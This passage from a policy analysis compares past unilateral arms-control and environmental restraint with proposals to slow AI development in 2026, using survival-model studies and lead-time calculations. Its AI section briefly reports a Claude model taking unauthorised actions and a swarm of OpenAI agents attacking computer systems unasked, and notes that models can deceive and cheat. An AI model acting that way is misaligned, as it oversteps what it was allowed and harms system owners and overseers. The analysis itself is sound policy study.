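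A large group of members also makes the next test more embarrassing. After Australia joined in 2022, the Lowy Institute argued that a norm against such tests had already emerged. That seems premature, since only non-members have reason to break the norm and it has not yet faced much pressure. But 54 companies from 17 countries have also backed the commitment, and a government that scatters debris through their orbits would anger firms it may want to do business with.

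None of this reduces the existing danger to American satellites. Russia and China have shown that their missiles work, and they can keep them ready without another test. They also face no penalty for staying outside the pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests have little military use. If that is right, Moscow and Beijing may refrain from testing for their own reasons while refusing to endorse an American rule.

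### Russia's missile moratorium and the other two cases

Russia's conditional moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, announced in February 2019, also came without a treaty. It lasted six and a half years.

| | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Intermediate-range missiles, 2019 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | United States | Russia | United States |
| Condition | None for the main cuts | No American missiles in the region | None |
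| Main rivals' response | Similar cuts in eight days | None | None |
| Ease of checking | Hard, because warheads are small and easy to hide | Disputed | Easy, because radar can track debris |
| Position in December 2026 | Far fewer weapons, doubts about Russia | Ended in August 2025 | No known breach, main rivals outside |

Moscow made more effort to win support than its critics usually acknowledge. In January 2019 it showed foreign officials the 9M729, the cruise missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty, but most NATO governments ignored the display. That September President Vladimir Putin wrote to several dozen leaders about the moratorium, and in October 2020 he offered mutual inspections. Dmitry Stefanovich, in another annex to the study, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

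The United States saw the offer as an attempt to keep an advantage. It said that Russia had already deployed the 9M729, so a freeze would have left only one side with missiles of this range. It also wanted such missiles in Asia to counter China, which neither the INF Treaty nor the Russian offer covered. After ending the moratorium, Russia deployed a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, in Belarus in December 2025. It had already fired one at Ukraine in November 2024, but Stefanovich does not count that as a deployment.

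Only the 1991 initiative succeeded, and the two sides' shared interest in getting rid of much the same weapons seems to have mattered more than ease of verification. Bush also left Gorbachev free to choose his own list of cuts. Warheads are the hardest of the three to monitor, yet Moscow reciprocated, while it rejected a ban on anti-satellite tests that anyone with a good radar could verify. The anti-satellite pledge offers Russia and China a single rule, written in Washington, about a weapon that is more useful against the United States than against them.

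## Comparisons across cases and statistical studies of accession

The 1991 nuclear cuts succeeded quickly, while later pledges by Russia and the United States failed to win over their rivals. Both outcomes have several plausible explanations. Researchers have tried to narrow such explanations down by comparing a few initiatives in depth or by analysing when many countries joined the same treaty.

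### Three initiatives and too many explanations

Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, and the 1991 cuts to tactical nuclear weapons. For each case, they examine relations between the US and Soviet governments, domestic politics, the state of weapons development, how the leader announced the measure, and its results. Because the outcomes differed, the cases can be compared to look for conditions that separate success from failure.

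| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1985 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Tense, though both sides had reasons to improve them | Distrustful, with arms talks just resumed | Close |
| Weapons programmes | American weapons tested, but stocks small and value in doubt | American build-up under way, Soviet one slowing | Both sides had finished a build-up |
| Private warning to the rival | Apparently none | One day | A few hours, with a briefing and a telephone call |
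| The leader's standing | President for ten months | In office for four months and little known in Washington | Had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985 |
| Rival's response | Signed a treaty after 2 years 4 months, but expanded its programme | None during the halt | Similar cuts in eight days |

Almost every condition improved between 1985 and 1991, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that they can't tell whether Bush's personal approach, his good relationship with Gorbachev or the size of his cuts best explains why Moscow took him seriously, and they suspect that all three helped. If each of the first four conditions in the table were rated only as good or bad, there would be 16 possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them.

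Their suggestion that initiatives may do better once weapons programmes have levelled off has the same weakness. It fits both 1985 and 1991, yet they write that the influence of weapons development on the 1991 cuts "remains unclear". There is also little evidence for the advice to warn a rival privately, since Nixon apparently gave no warning and still got a treaty.

Research has found that responses to unilateral initiatives often come late or indirectly. This makes successes hard to count, as the disagreement over Gorbachev's halt shows. An analyst who sets no time limit can credit almost any initiative with some later agreement.

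Leaders often act alone because a problem is urgent or a joint measure is out of reach. But Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival will read the signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust by going first, since unilateral steps would work best between governments that already trust each other and need them least. Bidgood and Revill expect nuclear initiatives to have poor prospects while the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and think that space and biological weapons may offer openings sooner. Reports in late 2026 of Chinese and American weapons tests in space make an early opening there less likely.

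They present all this only as hypotheses because they have so few cases. In an annex to their study, Rabia Akhtar draws a different lesson from India and Pakistan. She argues that unilateral steps there may not lead to negotiations, and are useful mainly because they gain time and make the other side's behaviour a little more predictable.

The political scientist William Rose had studied the same problem during the Cold War. Rose (1988), in *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*, combined theory with case studies of American policy. Rose considered factors including the bargaining process, what a rival would gain or lose by reciprocating, and conditions inside and outside the Soviet Union. Rose (1992), in *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*, examined six one-off offers that came with a condition. A leader risks less by making a conditional offer than by stopping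 first, so lessons from those six cases may not apply to leader-first restraint. Rose's factors overlap with those of Bidgood and Revill, but this is weak confirmation because both studies are largely about Washington and Moscow.

### How researchers analyse joining dates

Researchers studying a widely joined treaty can compare well over a hundred countries. They usually analyse the joining dates with survival models, which estimate how long a country stays outside the treaty. Medical researchers use the same kind of model to study how long patients live after a treatment.

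If 100 countries are free to join a treaty and 20 join in each of the first two years, the rate of joining rises from 20 to 25 per cent, because only 80 countries were still outside when the second year began. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. Countries that never join stay in the calculation, like the open gaps in the case histories.

The most common version, the Cox model, multiplies a baseline hazard, which may change from year to year, by the effect of each country's characteristics:

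hazard = baseline × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as the number of trade agreements a country has signed, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic is associated with joining. If b for trade agreements is 0.3, one more agreement multiplies the hazard by about 1.35. A country with a 10 per cent chance of joining each year would then have a 13.5 per cent chance, and its expected wait would fall from 10 years to about 7.4.

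The standard model assumes that countries decide independently, but governments watch one another. When one country ratifies soon after its neighbour, the dates alone cannot show why. It may have followed the neighbour's example. Both may have reacted to the same scientific report, or have similar economies and so similar reasons to join. The neighbour may even have gone first because it expected the other to follow.

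Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models how governments respond to one another's decisions to join. In each period, every government decides whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Joining is a strategic complement if each new member gives outsiders more reason to join, which leads them to join earlier, and a strategic substitute if it gives them less reason, which leads them to join later.

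As membership in the Montreal Protocol grew, its trade rules made staying out more costly, as in Barrett's tipping model, but each new member's cuts also protected the ozone layer for countries outside the protocol, as in Hoel's model. Theory alone cannot settle which effect was stronger. Wagner used ratification dates to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, countries' ratification decisions influenced one another for the protocol, Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties. He then ran counterfactual experiments, recalculating the outcome under altered assumptions, to explore which mechanisms could produce this influence.

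This is a better way to study mutual influence than counting how many countries joined after their neighbours, but its results depend on how well the model describes governments' other motives. For example, the March 1988 report of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere may have hurried many governments at once. If a model allowed only for steadily growing benefits, the resulting cluster of ratifications could look like mutual influence.

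### Trade agreements as a way to bring countries in

Trade agreements allow a more direct test of one inducement, because countries signed them at different times and only some contain environmental clauses. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) uses a World Bank database to identify 44 regional trade agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-five of them include the United States, the European Union or Canada.

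The earliest of these agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994, when most countries had already joined the original protocol. Lundberg and colleagues therefore studied four later amendments. Countries had to ratify each one separately or risk losing trade in the chemicals it added. Despite this risk, industrial countries took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the London Amendment of 1990, and developing countries took 7.8.

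The study estimated the effect of trade agreements with two models. A Cox model compared countries, controlling for region, income group and developing-country status under the protocol. A Poisson regression compared each country with itself over time, controlling for changes common to all countries in a given year. Each model used about 1,300 to 1,450 yearly observations per amendment.

| Amendment | Rise in ratification rate per trade agreement: Cox | Same: Poisson | Further rise per ozone clause: Cox | Same: Poisson |
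|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14% | 33% | 34% | 180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5% | 61% | 10% | 112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8% | 48% | 16% | 77% |

In both models, countries ratified sooner if they had more trade agreements, though the Cox estimate for the Montreal Amendment is only weakly significant. The evidence that ozone clauses had a separate effect is much weaker. None of the four Cox estimates for the clauses is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the London estimate is consistent with anything from a quarter fewer ratifications a year to more than twice as many. The clauses are significant only in the Poisson model, which Lundberg and colleagues prefer because it controls for lasting differences between countries.

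The Poisson model has its own problem, however, because it compares a country with its own past and may find a strong link even where none exists. In a survival analysis a country leaves the data once it has ratified, so ratification always falls in its last year in the data. The running total of trade agreements can only rise, so it is also at its highest in that year. Adjusting for the calendar year does not reliably fix this. The problem might explain why the Poisson estimates are usually larger and look so precise.

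Alternatively, a government opening its country to the world may sign trade agreements and ratify environmental ones in the same few years without either causing the other. The safest reading is that countries with more to gain from trade ratified the amendments sooner, and that making ratification a condition of a trade deal may have hurried some late ratifiers.

A comparison across treaties supports the same conclusion. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and sorts their trade rules into 28 types that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it. Agreements with more restrictive rules attracted more members after they took effect, and governments amended them more often.

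In one of its examples, the members of an Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did so.

A sample this broad includes treaties that few countries joined, which helps to correct the bias towards famous successes. One convention on industrial accidents has stayed at 18 members for a decade. But negotiators may write trade rules into the agreements where they expect those rules to work, which would exaggerate the rules' apparent effect. The researchers also note a 2003 study of the Montreal Protocol by Kurt Beron and colleagues, which disputes that the trade rules made the protocol more attractive to join. The case histories are more persuasive about South Korea than the statistics are about the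 membership as a whole.

### Would countries have made the cuts anyway?

Joining a treaty matters less if the treaty requires little. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with treaties because they have promised only what they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties and concluded that enforcement was seldom important. Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

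The two-country example used earlier to explain Hoel's model shows why. Each country would cut pollution by 6 units if it acted for itself, and by 8 units under the best equal deal.

| Cut the treaty requires | Change from no treaty | Each country's gain if both comply | What one country gains by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 10.7 |

A treaty that requires 6 would have perfect compliance and no effect, so a record of full compliance cannot show whether a treaty works or changes nothing. Raising the requirement from 7 to 8 adds 3 to each country's gain but 8 to the temptation to cheat.

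James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the first Montreal targets were close to the top row of such a table. They treated CFC cuts as something each country provides for itself, to the extent that its income and preferences justify. On that theory, cuts should rise almost linearly with income. They found this pattern in the late 1980s, and also found larger cuts in countries with more political and civil freedom. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they call the cuts "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior".

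The main dispute has been over their data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that many of their emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that these overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the United Nations. Wagner also argued that the World Resources Institute's estimation method seemed to create the link with income. If an institute estimates a country's missing emissions from the size of its economy, those estimates will track income whatever the country did.

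Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only the institute's information to respond to. This is a fair defence of their model of how governments decided, but it gives less support to the claim that countries had really made the cuts, which is the claim that matters for judging whether the treaty was needed.

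Cuts made before a treaty takes effect can look voluntary even if the treaty caused them. A company that cut its use of CFCs in 1988, after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol but before it took effect, may have done so because it knew limits were coming.

Other economists have reached the opposite conclusion about the treaty's effect. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected if countries managed CFCs jointly with those expected if each acted for itself, and found that the protocol had an effect beyond what countries would have done alone. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the protocol's limits on CFCs set off a substantial increase in research on substitutes, which fits the history of DuPont's own research.

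The two sides may partly be describing different periods. Europe could meet most of the original 50 per cent cut by giving up spray cans, so the treaty was undemanding there at first. The complete phase-out that members agreed in 1990 was far harder to achieve without cooperation, and the substitutes that made it possible mostly came after governments began to regulate.

#### Why countries did more than the protocol required

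Many countries went further than the protocol's limits. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, examined the three years before and after countries signed trade agreements, in a sample of 265 agreements and 874 such periods. On average, a country used about 1,400 weighted tonnes less CFCs per year than its target allowed. After a country signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, this margin shrank by about 980 tonnes. Agreements with an ozone clause prevented this loss, and it made no clear difference whether the trade partners could enforce the clause.

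Such a wide margin has several possible causes. Downs and colleagues would take it as a sign of undemanding targets. In Lundberg and colleagues' theoretical model, governments leave a margin because they cannot predict emissions exactly and want to avoid breaking the rules by accident. A treaty that has led companies to invent cheap substitutes will also make its own targets easier to beat. The margin shows that most countries found the limits easy to meet at the time, but not that they would have met them without a treaty.

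Shallow treaties are nonetheless common. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, observe that democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements in recent decades and that most lack effective enforcement or monitoring. A shallow treaty that many states accept can achieve more in total than a strict one that few accept, but Spycher and Winkler (2022) note that such broad agreements still usually fall well short of the best possible outcome.

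The meaning of a short treaty gap or holdout gap depends partly on whether the rival accepts inspections. The Soviet Union could sign the Biological Weapons Convention readily partly because nobody would inspect its laboratories. A rival that joins late but accepts inspections may give the leader more protection than one that joins early without them.

### Why nobody has isolated the leader's effect

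Case comparisons and statistical studies agree most on motives. Both suggest that outsiders join when membership saves them money or protects their trade. Their findings differ on how much effect the treaties themselves had, at least for ozone. Neither kind of study has measured how much sooner a rival stops because a leader stopped first.

All potential followers see a leader's example at the same time, which is the main obstacle to measuring its effect. Every country could observe the American spray-can ban of 1978, so there is no comparison group of similar countries without a leader. Kaczmarek and Newman could at least try to measure the effect of American bribery prosecutions, because prosecutors pursued companies from some countries and not others. There is no such variation when a government renounces a weapon.

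Studies of ratification dates also start measuring too late, because they can begin only when there is something to ratify. The Montreal Protocol came nine and a half years after the American ban, and the amendments that Lundberg and colleagues studied came at least twelve years after it. Most of the wait that matters to a leader was over by then. Such data also leave out offers that never became treaties, and they record legal promises instead of conduct.

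Leaders tend to give up practices that have lost their value, so a researcher would also want cases in which the leader stopped for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as a domestic scandal or accident. The American bribery law, which grew out of Watergate, comes closest, but a researcher cannot tell from one case how long the main rivals would have taken to act without it.

A proper dataset would have to list activities that leading states gave up and comparable ones that they kept, and record when each rival changed its conduct. If rivals stopped within five years in 20 per cent of cases without a leader's example and in 40 per cent of cases with one, a researcher would need, by a standard calculation, about 80 cases of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even this doubling. The weapons, chemicals and business practices examined here provide about a dozen cases with a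 leader, and nobody has assembled the matching list of cases without one.

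## How the record bears on slowing AI development

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to make it safer. No law or treaty required its rivals to wait too. This is leader-first restraint by a company instead of a state. Because the leaders in AI are only months ahead, a slow response from rivals would do more damage than it did with spray cans or bribery.

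### One company, one country or everyone at once

Proposals to slow AI development differ in who would go first and in whether others must agree beforehand.

| Proposal | Who slows first | What others must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company restraint | One company | Nothing | Anthropic's training delay |
| National restraint | The United States | Nothing, but it resumes if talks fail | The AI Futures Project's plan |
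| Conditional halt | Nobody alone | Agree to stop too | PauseAI's proposed treaty |

Many advocates of a pause ask only for a conditional halt, as the quotations in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* show. PauseAI, the biggest activist group in the field, wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that stopping puts none of them at a disadvantage. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, wants conditional agreements among company leaders, then between the United States and China, and finally worldwide. Opponents' frequent objection that China would race ahead while America paused applies to a country pausing alone. Under a conditional halt, the leader does not risk losing ground while it waits for others to join, but the halt may never start.

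The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the leading state to slow down first. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

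### What companies and governments had done by early December 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask their own employers to slow down alone, and wrote that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to.

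After two incidents came to light in late July, Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents, a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the company as the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

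1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Amodei had also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, whose commerce ministry called his essay "further proof" that the United States sought technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War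 script*).

Later that month, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A week later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that Trump had turned down wider cooperation.

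Trump preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for internal controls on advanced models, a separate internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, but none of these four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

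Amodei (2026) announced the training delay in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but describes several steps Anthropic had taken or would take alone.

- It moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January.
- It reassigned more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).
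- It paused model launches and gave outside evaluators employee-like access, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

Amodei also proposed that the law require a longer wait of this kind, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

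### How much time these steps buy

A six-week delay in training could delay dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland estimates a median delay of only two to three days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. The waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they would apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) also modelled them in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

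| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3½ to 5 months for the same two milestones | 126 days until superintelligence, for a 60-day wait |

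The agreement between the columns is weaker support than it looks, because both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. But Gould and Bostock give a simple explanation for the small effect. While a new model is on hold, researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. On these estimates, his proposed waiting period would add less than half a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

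### How long a lead lasts

A leader that slows down alone will eventually lose its lead. Suppose the rival, at normal speed, would need L months to reach the leader's starting position. If the rival advances at r times normal speed and the leader slows to s times normal speed, the lead shrinks by r − s every month and lasts L/(r − s) months.

In his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The table uses a lead of three months for a company over its nearest competitor, and leads of seven and twelve months for America over China. In the table, the rival continues at normal speed, so r is 1.

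| Leader's speed | 3-month lead lasts | 7-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt (0) | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Half speed (0.5) | 6 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarter speed (0.75) | 12 months | 28 months | 48 months |

If a rival moves at the leader's original speed, a leader that slows to half speed until the rival catches up delays dangerous AI no longer than one that halts completely. With a seven-month lead, the slowdown can last 14 months rather than seven, but the leader makes seven months of progress in that time. It ends up seven months behind its original schedule, as it would after a seven-month halt. In general, the delay when the rival catches up is L(1 − s)/(r − s), where L is the lead in months and s and r are the speeds of the leader and the rival as fractions of the leader's original speed. When r is 1, the delay always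 equals L.

A country seven months ahead can therefore delay dangerous AI by at most seven months before its rival catches up. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the United States could gain at most the lower end of Amodei's "year or two" by slowing down alone. To gain more time, it would need China to slow down too.

#### Comparing the lead with past response gaps

The next table applies the response gaps from earlier cases to a seven-month lead. It shows where the leader would stand when the rival matches its restraint, assuming the rival continues at normal speed until then.

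| Case | Response gap | Position after a full halt | Position after half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | 8 days | Almost 7 months ahead | Almost 7 months ahead |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | 8 weeks | 5 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | 7 months | Level | 3½ months ahead |
| All nuclear tests, 1991 | 12 months | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
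| Biological weapons, 1969 | 2 years 4 months | 21 months behind | 7 months behind |
| CFC sprays, 1978 | 9½ years | Nearly 9 years behind | Over 4 years behind |

Other countries took even longer to follow the leader on chemical weapons and foreign bribery, and the main rivals never matched Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing or Biden's anti-satellite pledge. Treaties take longer still, and only the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests entered into force within seven months of the leader's first step.

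No government would let itself fall nine years behind in AI. It would resume development well before then, so the restraint would end if other countries were slow to follow. The United States could wait twenty years for other countries to ban foreign bribery because it was losing only contracts and could bear that loss. A country that believes its security depends on leading in AI would not wait nearly as long.

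The two fastest responses also came in favourable conditions. In 1991 both governments wanted to get rid of largely the same weapons, and in 1963 Khrushchev had just finished a nuclear test series. In 2026, neither China's AI programme nor America's is anywhere near a natural stopping point.

#### When the rival's speed depends on the leader's

The rival's speed probably depends on the leader's, though the calculations so far have assumed that it doesn't. Amodei concedes that a company at the front also accelerates the rest of the field. Others can copy its methods and see which ideas work. If half of China's progress came from following American companies, its speed would halve during a full American halt, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the lead would last 28 months.

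A slowdown could also make the rival go faster. Its government might spend more because it sees a chance to win, or frustrated researchers and investors might move there. If the rival's speed rose to 1.25, a full halt would use up the lead in less than six months.

Export controls are another way to change the rival's speed, and Amodei's plan depends on them. If a chip shortage held China to 70% of full speed while the United States went at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 35 months and delay dangerous AI by about a year and a half, which is within the range he wants. But nobody has shown that export controls can slow China by almost a third for nearly three years.

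Recursive self-improvement makes all these figures less reliable, because the formula gives a month of lead the same value at any time. If AI automates its own development, the first developer to reach that point may quickly extend its lead, and a seven-month lead could become decisive or worthless depending on when the leader slowed down.

### The case for going first

#### It may convince China

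Lifland's main diplomatic argument is that a pause would show seriousness. The theory of costly signals supports this if pausing is a real sacrifice. American companies plainly want to keep advancing, so stopping would be a stronger signal than Bush's decision to scrap weapons his navy no longer wanted. The experiments on climate policy, in which only unconditional pledges raised support abroad, are consistent with the argument.

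Anthropic's training delay is a weak signal by this standard. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but if Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, the sacrifice was small. The company also had a selfish reason to wait, which was to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The reassignment of more than 100 employees may be more convincing, because the company loses their previous work for every month the reassignment lasts.

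Beijing's reaction in September shows another obstacle, which is that one company's restraint may do little to reassure it, especially when the company's chief executive also asks Washington to restrict China. Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers whom the state-run *Global Times* consulted, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while advocating restrictions to slow it down and openly seeking a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Stan observes that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. American officials had similar doubts about Gorbachev's test halt, which they suspected was aimed at Reagan's missile defences.

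#### It gives safety researchers time

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been little use in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries people. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent worse behaviour. This makes extra time more valuable now than it was then, but only if companies use it for safety. Anthropic's staff transfers are at least a step towards that.

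It is harder to say how much time is enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that making them so small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a unilateral pause is useful mainly for its effect on negotiations.

#### It may reduce the fear of domination

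In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects an adversary to become unbeatable has reason to race harder or take dangerous risks to prevent it. An American slowdown would make that outcome less likely and could leave China more willing to negotiate.

The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's imagined debate adds that China has the stronger incentive to accept a mutual pause because it is losing the race. But a country that is behind also gains the most from continuing while the leader pauses. Being behind therefore does not settle whether China would rather join the leader in a pause, as in an assurance game, or keep going, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

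### The case against going first

The most common objection to slowing down is that the leader would lose its lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) raises this objection even to Amodei's limited proposals. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and endorses Amodei's answer to critics like Leavy, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

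A time limit would also cap how much of its lead the United States could lose. If it halted completely for two months and China did nothing, it could resume with its lead cut from seven months to about five. The two quickest responses in the table came within two months, but the next quickest took seven. The United States would therefore have learned only a little about China's intentions, because a government that needs longer to decide looks the same at first as one that has refused.

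#### Hidden work

China might agree to slow down but continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons through Biopreparat. Large training runs are harder to conceal than laboratories because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Astral Codex Ten's supporter thinks monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than the inspections countries have accepted for nuclear weapons.

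Research on better methods is much easier to hide. A few people can do it with modest computing power, and their results may let a country train a stronger model as soon as the halt ends. Soviet weapons designers did much the same before the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. In the United States, Anthropic also kept doing research while it delayed pretraining, so a suspicious rival could reasonably describe the delay as preparation.

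#### Weak verification

Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators could tell the American public whether a company was keeping its word, but they would do less to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

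Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. The comparison with missiles also somewhat understates how hard it would be to verify one, since inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit bases and count launchers, whereas much of the progress in AI consists of ideas and software.

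The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that governance cannot be limited to democratic countries and recommends a UN process to design verification methods that work between rivals with little trust in each other. The new channel between Washington and Beijing may help contain an accident, but it gives neither country a way to check what the other is building. Until such methods exist, an American government would have to judge China's response mainly from its own intelligence.

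### Denying chips to countries outside a treaty

If China will not follow an example, it might still respond to trade pressure. Some draft treaties on superintelligence would have members monitor their own AI chips and deny chips to non-parties, much as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol threatened to cut outsiders off from trade in CFCs. Their drafters accept serious drawbacks, including the loss of America's technological lead and the risk that inspections would expose secrets.

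Chips look well suited to this purpose. American companies design most of the advanced ones, factories in Taiwan make them, and those factories depend on Dutch machines. In the earlier model of a trade ban, eight of ten equal states had to join before the rest gained by joining too. For AI chips, a few supplier countries could reach that tipping point, provided they all enforced the ban.

However, the United States already restricts chip sales to China without a treaty. Suppose unrestricted access is worth 10 to China and existing controls reduce that value to 3.

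| Rule for members of the treaty | China's chip access inside | Outside | What it loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controls on China remain | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Members buy freely | 10 | 0 | 10 |
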